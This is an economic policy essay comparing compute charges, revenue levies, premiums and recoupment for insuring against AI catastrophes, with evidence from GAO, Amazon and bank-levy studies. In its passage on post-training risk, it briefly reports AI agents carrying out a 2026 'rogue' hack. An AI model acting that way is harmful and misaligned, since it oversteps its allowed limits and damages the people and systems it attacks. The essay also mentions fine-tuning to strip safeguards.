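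If a developer's answers are ignored when setting its own fee, they affect only its competitors' fees. Trout regards this as useful because, although developers would all save money by agreeing to give low estimates, each could gain by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' costs. However, this also gives developers a reason to exaggerate the danger. Trout's better safeguard is to make sure that the vast majority of respondents are independent experts, so that developers' dishonest answers, whether too low or too high, don't move the estimate much.

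Collusion is a more technical weakness. A group could agree to give the same answer and to predict that hardly anyone will give it, which would make the answer look surprisingly common. Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for whistleblowers. Participants also would not be allowed to poll experts themselves just before the official survey, because they could then base their predictions on the poll instead of their own opinions.

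A survey can be wrong even if everyone answers honestly. The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards experts for reporting what they believe, but they may have no good basis for choosing between a 0.1% chance of disaster and a 0.02% chance. Choosing the lower figure would cut the fee from $50 million to $10 million. If everyone has read the same mistaken paper, the mistake won't show up in the scores, and it will be corrected only slowly as years pass without a disaster. Trout acknowledges that both the survey method and quadratic financing need more testing. The survey is still a reasonable way to collect opinions when the alternative is one official's guess, but it doesn't provide new evidence about the risk.

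### Whether compute tracks danger

Trout's criticism of the nuclear indemnity fee, which depended only on a plant's maximum power output, also applies to a flat compute charge. At an invented rate of $30 per megawatt, a 3,000-megawatt reactor would owe $90,000 a year whether its operators were careful or careless. The owner could lower the bill only by building a smaller reactor. Likewise, a developer can lower its compute charge only by using fewer operations, and gets no discount for six more months of safety tests.

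Trout's own fee has the same problem if the agency surveys experts only about compute. Better safety work could persuade the experts to lower next year's estimates, but the lower fees would benefit every developer, including those that had done none of the work. Trout mentions individualized fees, which would help if the agency asked about each developer separately, but experts would find that survey much harder to answer.

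The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, whereas a reactor's power stays fixed once the plant is built. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that training an image classifier to a standard set in 2012 took 44 times fewer operations by 2019, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. For modern language models, Ho and colleagues' central estimate is about six times a year. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with training compute, then measured how fast the best models improved beyond what added compute explains. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a factor of 50.

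The table shows how this affects a fixed charge of $50 million per 10²⁶ operations. Each row tracks the charge over time for training a model of the same capability, which takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | $50 million | $29 million | $17 million | $10 million |
| 6 times | $50 million | $8.3 million | $1.4 million | $230,000 |
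| 50 times | $50 million | $1 million | $20,000 | $400 |

The state's total revenue need not fall this way, because developers may use the savings to train more capable models. If the three firms still used ten units a year between them, the state would still collect $500 million, but the models would be more dangerous. Many more companies could also afford to train models that only the largest developers can train today. If the compute needed to train a given model fell sixfold each year, a model that now needs 10²⁶ operations would need about 5 × 10²³ in three years, far below any threshold based on today's frontier.

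Thresholds may already be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4, 2026 that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute behind Claude models, and that better algorithms have contributed most to recent gains in capability. A charge starting at 10²⁶ operations would have collected nothing for most of the Claude models released in 2026, though the largest may have exceeded that threshold, as a reader pointed out in the discussion of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

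Compute remains a better guide than revenue in one respect. Among models that share the same algorithms and data, more training compute produces a more capable model, and the developer knows how much compute it used before anyone uses the model. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But much of that research consists of experiments that never become a finished model, and a fee on large training runs would not cover most of them.

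### Adjusting for efficiency

A charge on effective compute is meant to correct for better algorithms. If efficiency improves sixfold in a year, a run of 10²⁶ operations next year counts as 6 × 10²⁶, and its developer owes $300 million. The improvement factor is hard to estimate. Across Ho and colleagues' full range, the charge for the same run would be anywhere from $50 million to $2.5 billion. Trout assigns the estimate to a government body such as the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, and developers would have a strong incentive to challenge it in court.

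Official estimates would also lag behind developers' private methods. Under an industry-average factor, a company with a secret improvement would pay too little, and a competitor using last year's algorithms would pay too much. Published research can only partly fill that gap. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. A factor based only on algorithms would therefore have missed most of the improvement. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, so the pattern may differ at the frontier.

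### Ways around the charge

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Suppose the larger model took 4 units of compute and the smaller one takes 0.2. If the law counts only the smaller model's own training, the developer owes $10 million for a model that may have much of the larger one's ability. That is fair if the developer has already paid $200 million for the larger model, but a competitor that distills the same model pays only $10 million. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of efficiency because the compute in their final training run doesn't explain their capabilities.

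Fine-tuning raises the same problem. A company can download a model's published weights and train it a little further, perhaps to remove its safeguards. If the original took 4 units and the company adds 0.01, a flat charge on the addition is $500,000. Sammet and Wale would require anyone who builds on a model to account for the data its earlier developers used. Under the rising schedule in the table, the addition would then cost $50 million × (4.01² − 4²), or about $4 million. This rule also stops a developer from avoiding the charge by training one large model in ten stages, each below the threshold. It is hard to apply to someone who secretly fine-tunes a model on a few rented chips.

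The law also has to specify which stages of training count. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Reinforcement learning then has the model attempt many problems and rewards its successes, so much of the compute goes into running the model instead of adjusting it. A charge limited to pretraining would encourage developers to shift effort into reinforcement learning. According to backslashN, Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ covers both stages, which suggests that a developer can count them together.

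Some of the danger comes only after training ends. A model given more compute for a task can try more approaches and work for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. The training charge on a model is the same whether its owner runs it for a minute or for a month. The charge would not have changed when OpenAI's agents carried out the 2026 hack. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that this hack fell outside California's frontier AI law.

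The state could also charge for running models, but that would mostly tax ordinary customers whose use creates little catastrophic risk. A narrower charge on large internal uses, such as running thousands of agents for research, would better target that risk.

Developers can also train abroad. The economist Brian Albrecht warns in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) that an American compute tax would drive training to places with lower taxes and cheap power, such as Canada or the Gulf states. A government could instead collect the charge when a developer offers the model in its market, wherever the training took place. The RAISE Act already makes payment a condition of operating in New York. But like a levy on domestic sales, such a charge would miss models sold only abroad.

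### Checking the count

Cloud providers could report large customers to the state, since they already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. To convert chip hours into operations, they would have to assume what share of its maximum speed each chip achieves. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and works at 40% of that speed, needs about 69 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At 30%, it performs only 7.5 × 10²⁵ in the same time, so a charge per operation would be a quarter lower. The developer knows the actual share, but the cloud provider may not. The state would also need to combine reports for customers that use several clouds, and the reports would not cover developers with their own data centers.

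Developers' own records would fill some of these gaps. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing by purpose, including research, and publish audited totals. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to deceive the auditors. On a $200 million charge, that would be $12 million, much smaller than the uncertainty about risk. Such logs would also let the state charge for research compute as a whole, so companies would gain less by splitting or relabeling a training run.

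A charge could also combine compute with other measures, as Friedman's shared liability formula does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee its agents. Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on it. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss is easy to game and leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, and both objections would apply to a charge based on it.

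Compute is probably more useful for deciding which companies must report to the state than for setting their charges. A company that uses an enormous amount of compute for AI research is worth inspecting even if each of its training runs uses fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and inspectors can then examine what its models do.

### The economists' case against taxing compute

Many economists think compute is a bad thing to tax. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) study how governments could raise money if AI reduced revenue from taxes on wages and consumption. In an article for Brookings, they compare a compute tax to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution, arguing that it would slow the growth that pays for public services. They are more sympathetic to taxing AI services that consumers buy.

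Albrecht bases a similar argument on a result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which implies that governments should generally avoid taxing goods that businesses use to make other goods, because this distorts production and reduces total output. Compute is used in drug research, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so a tax on it raises costs for all of them. Chips and data centers are also capital, and a tax that discourages investment can lower wages. Albrecht adds that the tax base is too small to pay for something like a universal basic income, and that no legislature could define "compute" without inviting evasion or taxing every laptop.

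These arguments are strongest against a tax meant to raise general revenue. An insurance fee covers a cost the developer would otherwise impose on others. A steelworks that might explode should pay for its own insurance, even during an industrial revolution, because exempting it would subsidize dangerous steelmaking. Albrecht accepts that a tax can correct for harm to others, but doubts that this supports taxing compute, because developers also create benefits they aren't paid for. Those benefits may justify a research subsidy, but they don't show which developer should pay for a catastrophe. A government can subsidize useful research and still charge for insuring dangerous models.

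The defense holds only to the extent that the fee matches the risk. If a developer's models create $20 million a year in expected losses and the developer pays $200 million, the other $180 million is a tax on an input, and the economists' objections apply to it in full. The evidence on efficiency suggests that a flat compute charge would often be wrong by that much.

The size of the base matters less here because the public layer in the example needs $500 million a year, a small fraction of the cost of a basic income. Relocation is still a problem, but defining what is charged is easier for a few large training runs than for all computing. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) rates a tax on operations as highly auditable, but rates its risk to innovation as high, compared with low for a token tax. Unlike a percentage of sales, a charge on training falls due before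 the developer has sold anything, which affects both prices and newcomers.

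## Who ends up paying

A developer loses the same amount of money whether it owes $200 million for training a model or on its sales, but the two charges give it different reasons to raise prices. People eventually bear the cost of either charge, whether as customers, owners, employees or suppliers. *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?* (Hebous and Klemm, 2026) makes this point about AI taxes in general.

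Nobody appears to have measured who ends up paying a charge on AI companies. The evidence comes from economic theory, GAO's simulations of charges for terrorism insurance, and studies of how Amazon and European banks responded to new taxes.

### When many firms compete

In a competitive market, most of the cost falls on whichever side finds it harder to change what it does. Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage change in the amount people buy or sell when the price changes by 1%. For a small charge,

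buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity),

with both elasticities written as positive numbers. If a 1% higher price leads firms to sell 3% more and customers to buy 1% less, buyers bear 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%. The split is the same whether the law bills the buyers or the sellers. If firms can supply any amount at the same cost per unit, buyers bear everything, because a competitive firm that absorbed part of the charge would sell at a loss.

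The rule assumes that no firm can set the market price and that every firm owes the charge. The first assumption is doubtful for AI because three companies supply the models behind most deployments.

### When a firm sets its own price

Suppose one firm sells subscriptions to an AI model, and demand is *p* = 100 − *q*, where *p* is the price in dollars and *q* is the number of subscribers in millions. The state takes 10% of its revenue. If serving a subscriber costs nothing, the firm's profit in millions of dollars is

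0.9 × (100 − *q*) × *q*.

The levy takes the same share of profit at every price, so $50 is still the most profitable price. The firm pays $250 million and its customers pay nothing extra.

Now suppose each subscriber costs the firm $20 in chips and electricity. Its profit is

0.9 × (100 − *q*) × *q* − 20*q*.

With the levy, the firm gains by adding subscribers until the extra revenue it keeps from one more, 0.9 × (100 − 2*q*), falls to the $20 cost of serving them. This happens at 38.89 million subscribers and a price of $61.11, compared with 40 million and $60 without the levy. The price rises because the levy takes a tenth of the firm's revenue while the firm still pays the full cost of serving each subscriber. The levy is $6.11 per subscriber and the price rises by $1.11, so pass-through is about 18%.

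The firm's profit falls by $239 million, slightly more than the $238 million the state collects, not just 82% of it. Customers lose another $44 million in value. The losses add up to more than the levy because some people stop subscribing, even though they would have paid more than it cost to serve them.

The 18% also depends heavily on how customers' sensitivity to price changes as the price rises. In this example, a 1% price rise at $60 makes customers buy 1.5% less, and they become more sensitive at higher prices. If a 1% rise instead cut purchases by 1.5% at every price, the firm would still charge $60 before the levy, but it would charge $66.67 afterward, and pass-through would be 100%. An economist who knew only the firm's current price, its costs and its customers' current sensitivity could not tell which case applied.

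At the 0.5% rate in the three-firm example, firms facing the same two kinds of demand would pass on about 17% and 100% of the levy to customers. Firm A's customers would therefore pay between $50 million and the whole $300 million of its levy. Even passing on the full levy would raise A's prices by only about 0.5%.

### How AI markets may differ

The calculation assumes a single seller that maximizes its current profit and can change its price at any time. A developer that sells below cost to win customers doesn't fit this description. It might keep its price the same and let investors pay the levy, or it might use the levy as an occasion to end its discount, in which case its price could rise by more than the levy.

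Competition can raise or lower the share of the levy that developers pass on to customers. If every competitor owes the levy, they all have a reason to raise prices, and pass-through moves toward its level in a competitive market. If customers can switch to an untaxed foreign model or run a free one on their own computers, a developer that raises its price will lose them. Even when prices rise, a business with a two-year fixed-price contract pays nothing extra until renewal, unless the contract lets the developer add new taxes to the bill.

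Some AI companies also earn money from advertising. *Taxing Cross-Border Services* (Hebous, Crowley and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical result for platforms that serve both users and advertisers. Much like the zero-cost case, a tax on advertising revenue changes nothing if operating costs are negligible. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* gives a similar reason why large internet companies might bear such taxes themselves. The argument is weaker for AI because every answer uses computing power. A levy that covered subscriptions but not advertising would also encourage a developer to show more advertisements, which would burden users by taking up more of their attention.

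### Why a compute charge need not raise today's price

A compute charge is a fixed cost for each model, so it doesn't depend on how many subscriptions the developer later sells. The firm in the example would set its price at $60 whether it had paid $20 million or $200 million for training, because any other price would earn it less. Its owners therefore bear the compute charge at first.

The charge can still affect customers by changing which models exist. Suppose two identical firms can serve the same customers, and each chooses how many to serve while taking the other's choice as given. The price is then $46.67, and each firm earns $711 million after the cost of serving its subscribers. If a model costs $700 million to train, each firm is left with a profit of $11 million. A compute charge of $20 million per model would turn that profit into a loss of $9 million. One firm would leave the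 market, and the other would raise the price to $60. The charge would raise $20 million, while the remaining firm's 40 million customers would pay $533 million more in total than at the old price.

With these numbers, both firms are close to giving up, whereas a charge on firms with comfortable profits would not change prices. But the example shows why the short-run answer, that owners pay, can be misleading. The developers most likely to give up are those that expect the least revenue from each model. Some developers would train a smaller model instead, so customers would pay the same price for a worse model.

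Albrecht warns in Economic Forces that a compute tax raises costs for every business that uses AI. A charge on training affects those businesses mainly through fewer or weaker models. A tax on all chips affects them more directly, because it also raises the cost of serving each customer. If that cost rose from $20 to $22 in the single-firm example, the price would rise by $1.

In theory, a tax on pure profit, like a fixed cost, shouldn't change a firm's best price. But *Global Spillovers of Taxation in the Online Advertising Market* (2020) found that increases in Facebook's corporate tax rate strongly affected advertising prices, and that the effect spread to other countries through trade. Real corporate taxes differ from a tax on pure profit, partly because they don't let firms deduct every cost of capital, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that a firm's owners bear a fixed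 charge.

Developers would probably bear most of a compute charge. Chipmakers and cloud companies could bear some of it if it reduced the rent that developers would pay for computing, and in a competitive market they would bear most of it if the supply of computing to developers were fixed. But training frontier models is only one use of AI chips, so owners could rent the chips to someone else if developers offered less.

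### GAO's estimates for insurance

GAO simulated how recoupment and a premium-like charge would affect insurance prices. It assumed that businesses buy 0.63% less commercial insurance when the price rises by 1%, which is the average of a low estimate of 0.43% and a high estimate of 0.82% from published research. It then tried two assumptions about how insurers set prices.

In the percentage load method, insurers add the charge to premiums and nothing more:

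price rise = annual charge ÷ annual premiums.

In the revenue target method, they raise prices until the extra premiums equal the charge, even though some customers leave:

price rise = (annual charge ÷ annual premiums) ÷ (1 − 0.63).

After the $40 billion attack in 2019 that GAO simulated, policyholders would pay $6.2 billion a year on top of premiums of $218 billion. That is a rise of 2.8% by the first method and 7.7% by the second. Businesses would buy 1.8% or 4.8% less insurance, respectively.

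GAO based the premium-like charge on the price of private reinsurance for other countries' terrorism schemes, which came to about $1.6 billion a year. Its main estimate assumed that buyers of terrorism cover would bear the whole charge. The price of cover would rise by about 16% or 43%, and they would buy 10% or 27% less, respectively.

| Charge | Amount per year | Premiums that bear it | Price rise, percentage load | Price rise, revenue target |
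|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoupment over 2 years, after an attack in 2017 | $13.2 billion | $209 billion | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| Recoupment over 5 years, after an attack in 2019 | $6.2 billion | $218 billion | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| Premium-like charge on terrorism cover alone | $1.6 billion | $10 billion | 15.8% | 42.7% |
| The same charge on all policies of the types TRIA covers | $1.6 billion | $205 billion | 0.8% | 2.1% |
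| The same charge on all property and casualty insurance | $1.6 billion | $572 billion | 0.3% | 0.8% |

In the table, collecting in advance raises customers' prices much more than recoupment only because the premium-like charge falls on a smaller base. Terrorism cover brings in about a twentieth of the premiums on which recoupment is charged. The premium-like charge collects about a quarter as much per year as recoupment after the 2019 attack, so on the same base it would raise prices by less. The longer collection period after the 2019 attack also cuts the price rise by more than half.

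GAO warns against comparing recoupment directly with a premium-like charge, which policyholders would pay every year whether or not an attack happened.

The percentage load estimates are more believable if insurers compete. An insurer that raised its prices by 8% to cover a 3% charge would lose business to one that raised them by 3%. GAO's elasticity doesn't capture this pressure because it describes businesses that buy less insurance, not those that switch insurers. GAO also allowed for a third possibility, that insurers absorb the charge and prices don't change. People in the industry disagreed about how likely that was. Some expected small insurers to pass on more of the cost because they had less room to absorb it.

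GAO calls its estimates uncertain and speculative, with good reason. Nobody had good data on what businesses paid for terrorism cover, so GAO assumed it was 5% of premiums on the relevant policies. A Treasury survey suggested 2.6%, which would increase the 16% rise to about 30%. The simulations also leave out the effect of the attack itself, which could make insurers charge more and customers want more cover. Some businesses would bear more of any charge because they could not easily drop cover. States require workers' compensation insurance, and lenders require terrorism cover for building projects.

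### What Amazon did about digital services taxes

The best measurements of a real revenue levy come from data on Amazon's fees. *Navigating the Amazon* (Langenmayr and Muddasani, 2025) tracks what Amazon charged other sellers for storing, packing and delivering goods between December 2017 and February 2022. France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom began to collect digital services taxes during those years, and Germany did not. The paper compares the change in fees after each country's tax began with the change over the same period in Germany and in the countries whose taxes had not yet begun.

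On average, fees rose by about half the tax. The estimated increases were 2.5% in France and 2.4% in Spain, where the tax was 3%, and 6.8% in Britain, where it was 2%. Italy's 1.6% was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In their revised version, Langenmayr and Muddasani (2026) conclude that Amazon raised its fees by roughly the full tax in most countries.

To see what shoppers paid, they then compared Amazon's prices for products it sold directly, which the tax didn't cover, with other sellers' prices for the same products sold through Amazon's warehouses, which the tax did cover. In the 2025 version, the other sellers' prices rose by 0.8% to 2.6% more than Amazon's. In Britain, France and Spain, shoppers paid 1.1 to 2.7 times the tax that Amazon owed on the sale. France and Spain restrict discounts on new books, and book prices there showed no such increase, which supports the view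 that the tax caused the other increases.

These numbers are uncertain. Fulfillment fees are only part of what sellers pay Amazon, and the researchers could not get a history of the commissions. Brexit and the pandemic happened in the same years and may explain some of the British increase, which was more than three times the tax. Amazon might also have raised its own prices once its competitors did, which would make the estimates for shoppers too low, but the researchers found no sign of this when they compared countries.

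Other evidence shows smaller effects. Tsai (2021), in *Incidence of Platform Fees*, found that sellers passed only about 45% of two earlier Amazon fee increases on to shoppers. eBay chose not to charge its British sellers for the tax, according to ITPro's *How tech firms are responding to the UK's Digital Services Tax*. These findings suggest that if an AI developer charged an application firm for a whole levy, the firm's customers might pay anywhere from less than half of the levy to more than the full amount.

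Hebous and colleagues found that countries' imports of digital services fell relative to other services after they adopted digital services taxes. This is consistent with higher prices but doesn't show who paid them. They also cite a French forecast, made before France's tax began, that consumers would bear 55% of it, businesses that use the platforms 40%, and the internet companies 5%. Google adds surcharges to advertisers' bills in several countries, at the full tax rate in Britain, Austria and Spain but at 2% in France, where the tax is 3%. These surcharges are weak evidence about the final price, since advertisers can bid less for each advertisement.

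A company can also raise prices without mentioning the tax, so the lack of a surcharge doesn't show that the company is bearing the tax itself. Amazon's Spanish fees rose, although its fee schedules never mentioned the Spanish tax. Maryland banned companies from adding its digital advertising tax to customers' bills as a separate surcharge, but a federal appeals court struck down the ban in August 2025 as a restriction on speech, according to Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax?*. Even without the ruling, companies could have raised their ordinary prices.

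When several firms in a supply chain owe a revenue tax on the same sale, the amounts they pass on can add up. *Taxing the Matchmakers* (Cole 2026) gives a hypothetical example from the travel industry in which a 3% tax takes about 39% of the firms' combined income. Firms with such thin margins would have to raise prices or leave the market. An AI levy that charged developers and application firms on all their sales would have the same effect.

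### What banks did about levies

Bank levies are a close parallel to a public AI fund because several European governments imposed them after the 2008 financial crisis to recover or prefund the cost of rescues. Hungary introduced the heaviest levy in 2010, charging large banks 0.53% of their assets and small banks 0.15%. *Incidence of Bank Levy and Bank Market Power* (Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk, 2013) used that difference to separate the levy's effect from everything else happening to Hungarian banks.

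After the levy, large banks raised the interest rate on existing home loans in Hungarian forints by 1.08 percentage points more than small banks did, and on those in foreign currency by 0.57 points more. The researchers found no increase for new borrowers or for small loans to businesses. Hungarian banks could change the rates on existing household loans whenever they liked, and high fees discouraged those households from switching banks, whereas new borrowers could shop around.

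The size of the overall effect is less certain, and it is weaker evidence than the pattern across borrowers. In the main estimate, large banks' margins rose by 0.84 percentage points relative to small banks' margins, more than twice the difference in the levy. When the comparison included more small banks, the relative rise was about 0.24 points, less than the difference in the levy.

Germany's levy was much lighter, and 77% of banks owed nothing. *Taxing Banks* (Buch, Hilberg and Tonzer, 2014) compared banks that owed the levy with banks that didn't and found no effect on the average bank's lending or interest rates in 2011, the levy's first year. But the banks with the largest levy bases lent less, charged borrowers more and paid savers less. One year was too short to show whether banks changed their business in other ways. The levy raised only €1.28 billion in two years for a fund with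 a target of €70 billion, so taxpayers carried nearly all the risk in the meantime.

*On the Incidence of Bank Levies* covers 23 EU countries between 2007 and 2013 and finds that levies raised both lending rates and deposit rates. Savers may have gained because the levies partly exempted deposits, which gave banks a reason to attract more of them. How a levy's assessment base is defined can therefore help some groups and hurt others.

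The Hungarian result is the most useful for AI, because a company that has built its software around one developer's model resembles a household with an existing mortgage, while a new customer can compare several models. If switching is expensive, a revenue levy could fall mainly on existing business customers. Rules that made switching easier would leave developers paying more of it.

### Present and future customers

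In the three-firm example, premiums and recoupment both cost an average of $0.5 billion a year over a very long period, before interest. Premiums spread that cost among everyone who buys AI services while the fund exists, but under recoupment most generations of customers pay nothing and one pays for the whole loss.

Premiums have the advantage of charging those who used AI before a disaster, but this advantage is limited because a fund needs decades to grow before it can cover much of the cost.

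Recoupment can also take decades. GAO simulated a $100 billion attack in 2019 that left $62.5 billion for the Treasury to recover at its discretion. With the surcharge capped at 3%, collection could take about 28 years under the revenue target method, or 10 years under the percentage load method. In the longer case, businesses would still be paying in the 2040s, including many that opened after the attack.

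One argument for charging later customers is that they benefit from an industry that survived because the state paid its victims. This argument is stronger for bank rescues, which keep banks open for their customers, than for an AI catastrophe, where most of the money would go to people outside the industry.

### The failed firm and the survivors

If firm A causes the catastrophe and fails, its shareholders lose only the value of their shares. Those who sold the year before lose nothing. A's former customers, who may have paid lower prices because A spent too little on safety, also owe nothing unless they move to B or C.

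The surviving firms' owners and customers share what is left. If A's revenue disappeared, B and C would owe a rate of 12.5%. At that rate, prices would rise by about 2% or 14%, depending on which of the two kinds of demand in the single-firm example applied. B's customers would pay between $0.7 billion and all $3.75 billion of its yearly bill. Prices might rise further because A was no longer competing, and none of that increase would go to the state.

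The state could shift more of the cost to the owners of the surviving firms by setting each firm's debt on the day of the catastrophe, based on its past sales. The debt would be a fixed cost, like a compute charge, and raising prices would not reduce it. But the owners would have more reason to object, and a firm whose sales fell would still owe the full amount.

### AI users and everyone else

If the state recovered $5 billion a year from all the policies that TRIA covers, premiums would rise 1.6% under GAO's percentage load method and about 4.2% under its revenue target method. A business that pays $10,000 a year for insurance would pay $160 to $420 more. If the state instead collected the same sum from AI revenue, all three developers stayed in business, and they passed on the full charge, a business that spends $10,000 a year on AI would pay about $530 more.

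The insurance surcharge is a cross-subsidy, in GAO's term, from businesses that avoid AI to those that use it. It also makes insurance more expensive. If GAO's elasticity holds, businesses would buy 1% to 2.7% less of it and could then need more public help after an ordinary fire or flood. If a government wants nearly everyone to share the cost of an AI catastrophe, general taxes would do this without raising the price of insurance.

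### What taxpayers still pay

Taxpayers can lose money even when the state collects every dollar it is owed. Suppose the government borrows $50 billion at 4% to cover a loss, then charges the industry $5 billion a year for ten years. Those payments are worth about $40.6 billion on the day of the loss, because the government pays interest while it waits. If the firms also deduct them from profits taxed at 21%, the payments are worth about $32 billion. Taxpayers therefore bear about $18 billion of the loss, even though the charges add up to $50 billion.

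A government might also stop collecting the surcharge. GAO notes that an attack large enough to trigger TRIA would probably weaken the economy, and one insurer doubted that the government would then recoup its spending at all. If a government waived the AI surcharge after five years, taxpayers would bear about $32 billion of the $50 billion.

GAO estimates that TRIA's free cover would be worth as much as $1.6 billion a year to insurers and their customers if the government expected to recover nothing. It would count no subsidy if the government expected to recover everything. GAO treats recovery after a loss as equivalent to payment before it, so its estimate leaves out the value of the government's willingness to wait for the money.

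Taxpayers can end up paying a larger share of the losses under premiums than under recoupment. If a catastrophe happens before premiums have built up a large enough fund, and the law allows no surcharge afterward, taxpayers pay the rest. GAO therefore suggests keeping recoupment as a second source of money.

| Charge | Who receives the bill | Who probably bears it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums before a loss | Insurers, policyholders or developers | Buyers of cover, especially those who must have it. Developers' owners bear a fixed yearly fee at first. Taxpayers bear losses beyond the fund unless the state can recover them later. | GAO's simulations and theory |
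| Surcharge after a loss | Policyholders under TRIA, or surviving developers in an AI scheme | Later policyholders, or the survivors' owners and later customers. Taxpayers bear interest, tax deductions and any sums the state doesn't recover. | GAO's simulations and arithmetic |
| Levy on AI revenue | Developers, and perhaps application firms | Customers and owners, in proportions that depend on demand and competition. Customers who can't easily switch bear more. | Theory, and studies of Amazon and banks |
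| Charge on training compute | The developer that trains the model | The developer's owners at first. Customers bear some of it later if developers train fewer or weaker models. | Theory only |

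## How each charge changes the care firms take

A charge makes a firm more careful only if the firm pays less when it becomes safer. A developer that owes $200 million whatever it does can't lower that bill by testing a model for longer. The incentive to take care depends on the marginal charge, the amount by which the bill changes when the firm takes one more precaution. The total bill matters for other reasons, such as whether a young company can afford it.

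No AI developer appears to have paid any of the four charges, so the evidence comes from theory, arithmetic on the three-firm example, and studies of how insurers and banks behave when someone else covers their losses.

A flat premium does not reward care. A revenue levy makes each extra sale slightly less profitable, and a compute charge does the same for large training runs, so both discourage activity. That may reduce danger, but neither charge falls when a developer makes the same sales or trains the same models more safely. They can also help or hinder care by accident. If firm C retrains a model to remove a dangerous flaw and uses 0.5 units of compute, a charge of $50 million per unit adds $25 million to the cost of the repair. If C instead delays a release and loses $1 billion of sales, it owes $5 million less under a 0.5% revenue levy.

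### What a precaution saves

Suppose firms A and B each have a 0.4% chance a year of causing a full $50 billion loss, and C has a 0.2% chance. These add up to the 1% in the example. For $20 million a year, C can take a precaution that cuts its chance to 0.1%. This prevents $50 million a year of expected loss (0.001 × $50 billion), so the precaution is well worth its cost.

Under recoupment by revenue share, C would owe 10% of any loss, or $5 billion. The precaution cuts the chance of that bill by 0.1 percentage points, which saves C an average of $5 million a year. That is less than the precaution's $20 million cost, so C won't take it. A poses the same danger but has a larger market share and would owe 60% of any loss. The same precaution would save A $30 million a year, so A would take it.

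| Charge | C saves from a precaution at C | A saves from the same precaution at A |
|---|---|---|
| Flat premium, revenue levy or compute charge | Nothing | Nothing |
| Recoupment by revenue share | $5 million | $30 million |
| Recoupment by compute share | $10 million | $20 million |
| Recoupment by share of measured risk | $50 million | $50 million |
| Premium equal to the firm's own expected loss | $50 million | $50 million |

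The table assumes that every firm survives and pays its share, including the one that caused the loss. It also leaves out the firm's retention, which gives the firm a separate reason to be careful.

Recoupment by measured risk does as well as a perfectly priced premium because C gains in two ways. Its share of any bill falls from 20% to 11%, and the chance of a bill falls from 1% to 0.9%, so its expected payment drops from $100 million a year to $50 million.

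A state that charged a flat premium might eventually notice that the industry had become safer and cut the total by $50 million. If it split the total among firms in proportion to revenue, C would get $5 million of that cut, and A and B would get the other $45 million for a precaution that C had paid for.

The last two rows of the table depend on whether officials can measure the improvement. If they detected half of it, C's premium would fall by $25 million and the precaution would still pay for itself, but it would not if they detected only a third. Developers would also put their effort into whatever the officials measured. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that critics of insurers as private regulators have found cases where insurers encouraged box-checking or hiding information.

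Even an accurate premium doesn't remove the pressure to release a model before competitors do. Suppose the precaution also delays C's next model, and C loses $60 million of profit to A and B. Customers can buy something similar from those firms, so society loses much less than $60 million. But C's private cost is now $80 million, against a saving of $50 million, so it refuses to take the precaution. The same article points out that insurers can't correct this kind of distortion through fair premiums alone, and would have to do something else, such as enforce a safety code or pay for safety research themselves.

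### If the firm would not survive

C's saving of $5 million assumes that it could pay its $5 billion share after causing a catastrophe. If C went bankrupt instead, it would pay no surcharge, and recoupment by revenue would give it no reason to take the precaution. Its owners would still want to avoid losing the company, with or without the surcharge.

A premium based on C's own risk still saves C $50 million, because C pays it every year while it is solvent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes such premiums as bringing expected losses forward, and cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes for firms that couldn't pay for their accidents. A yearly premium also affects managers who don't expect to stay long. An executive who runs a developer for four years has only about a 4% chance of facing a catastrophe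 in that time, but has to budget for the premium every year.

The risk-based shares in Friedman's proposal, which makes other frontier developers pay what a bankrupt one can't, also give firms a fairly good incentive to take care. Suppose the firm that causes a loss always fails, and the other two divide the $50 billion in proportion to their risk. C would owe a third of any loss that A or B caused, an expected cost of $133 million a year. With the precaution, it would owe a fifth, or $80 million a year. C would therefore save $53 million a year, even though it never paid for its own catastrophes. But C's third comes to $16.7 billion, more than its annual revenue. If C expected that bill to bankrupt it as well, it would have less reason to reduce its share.

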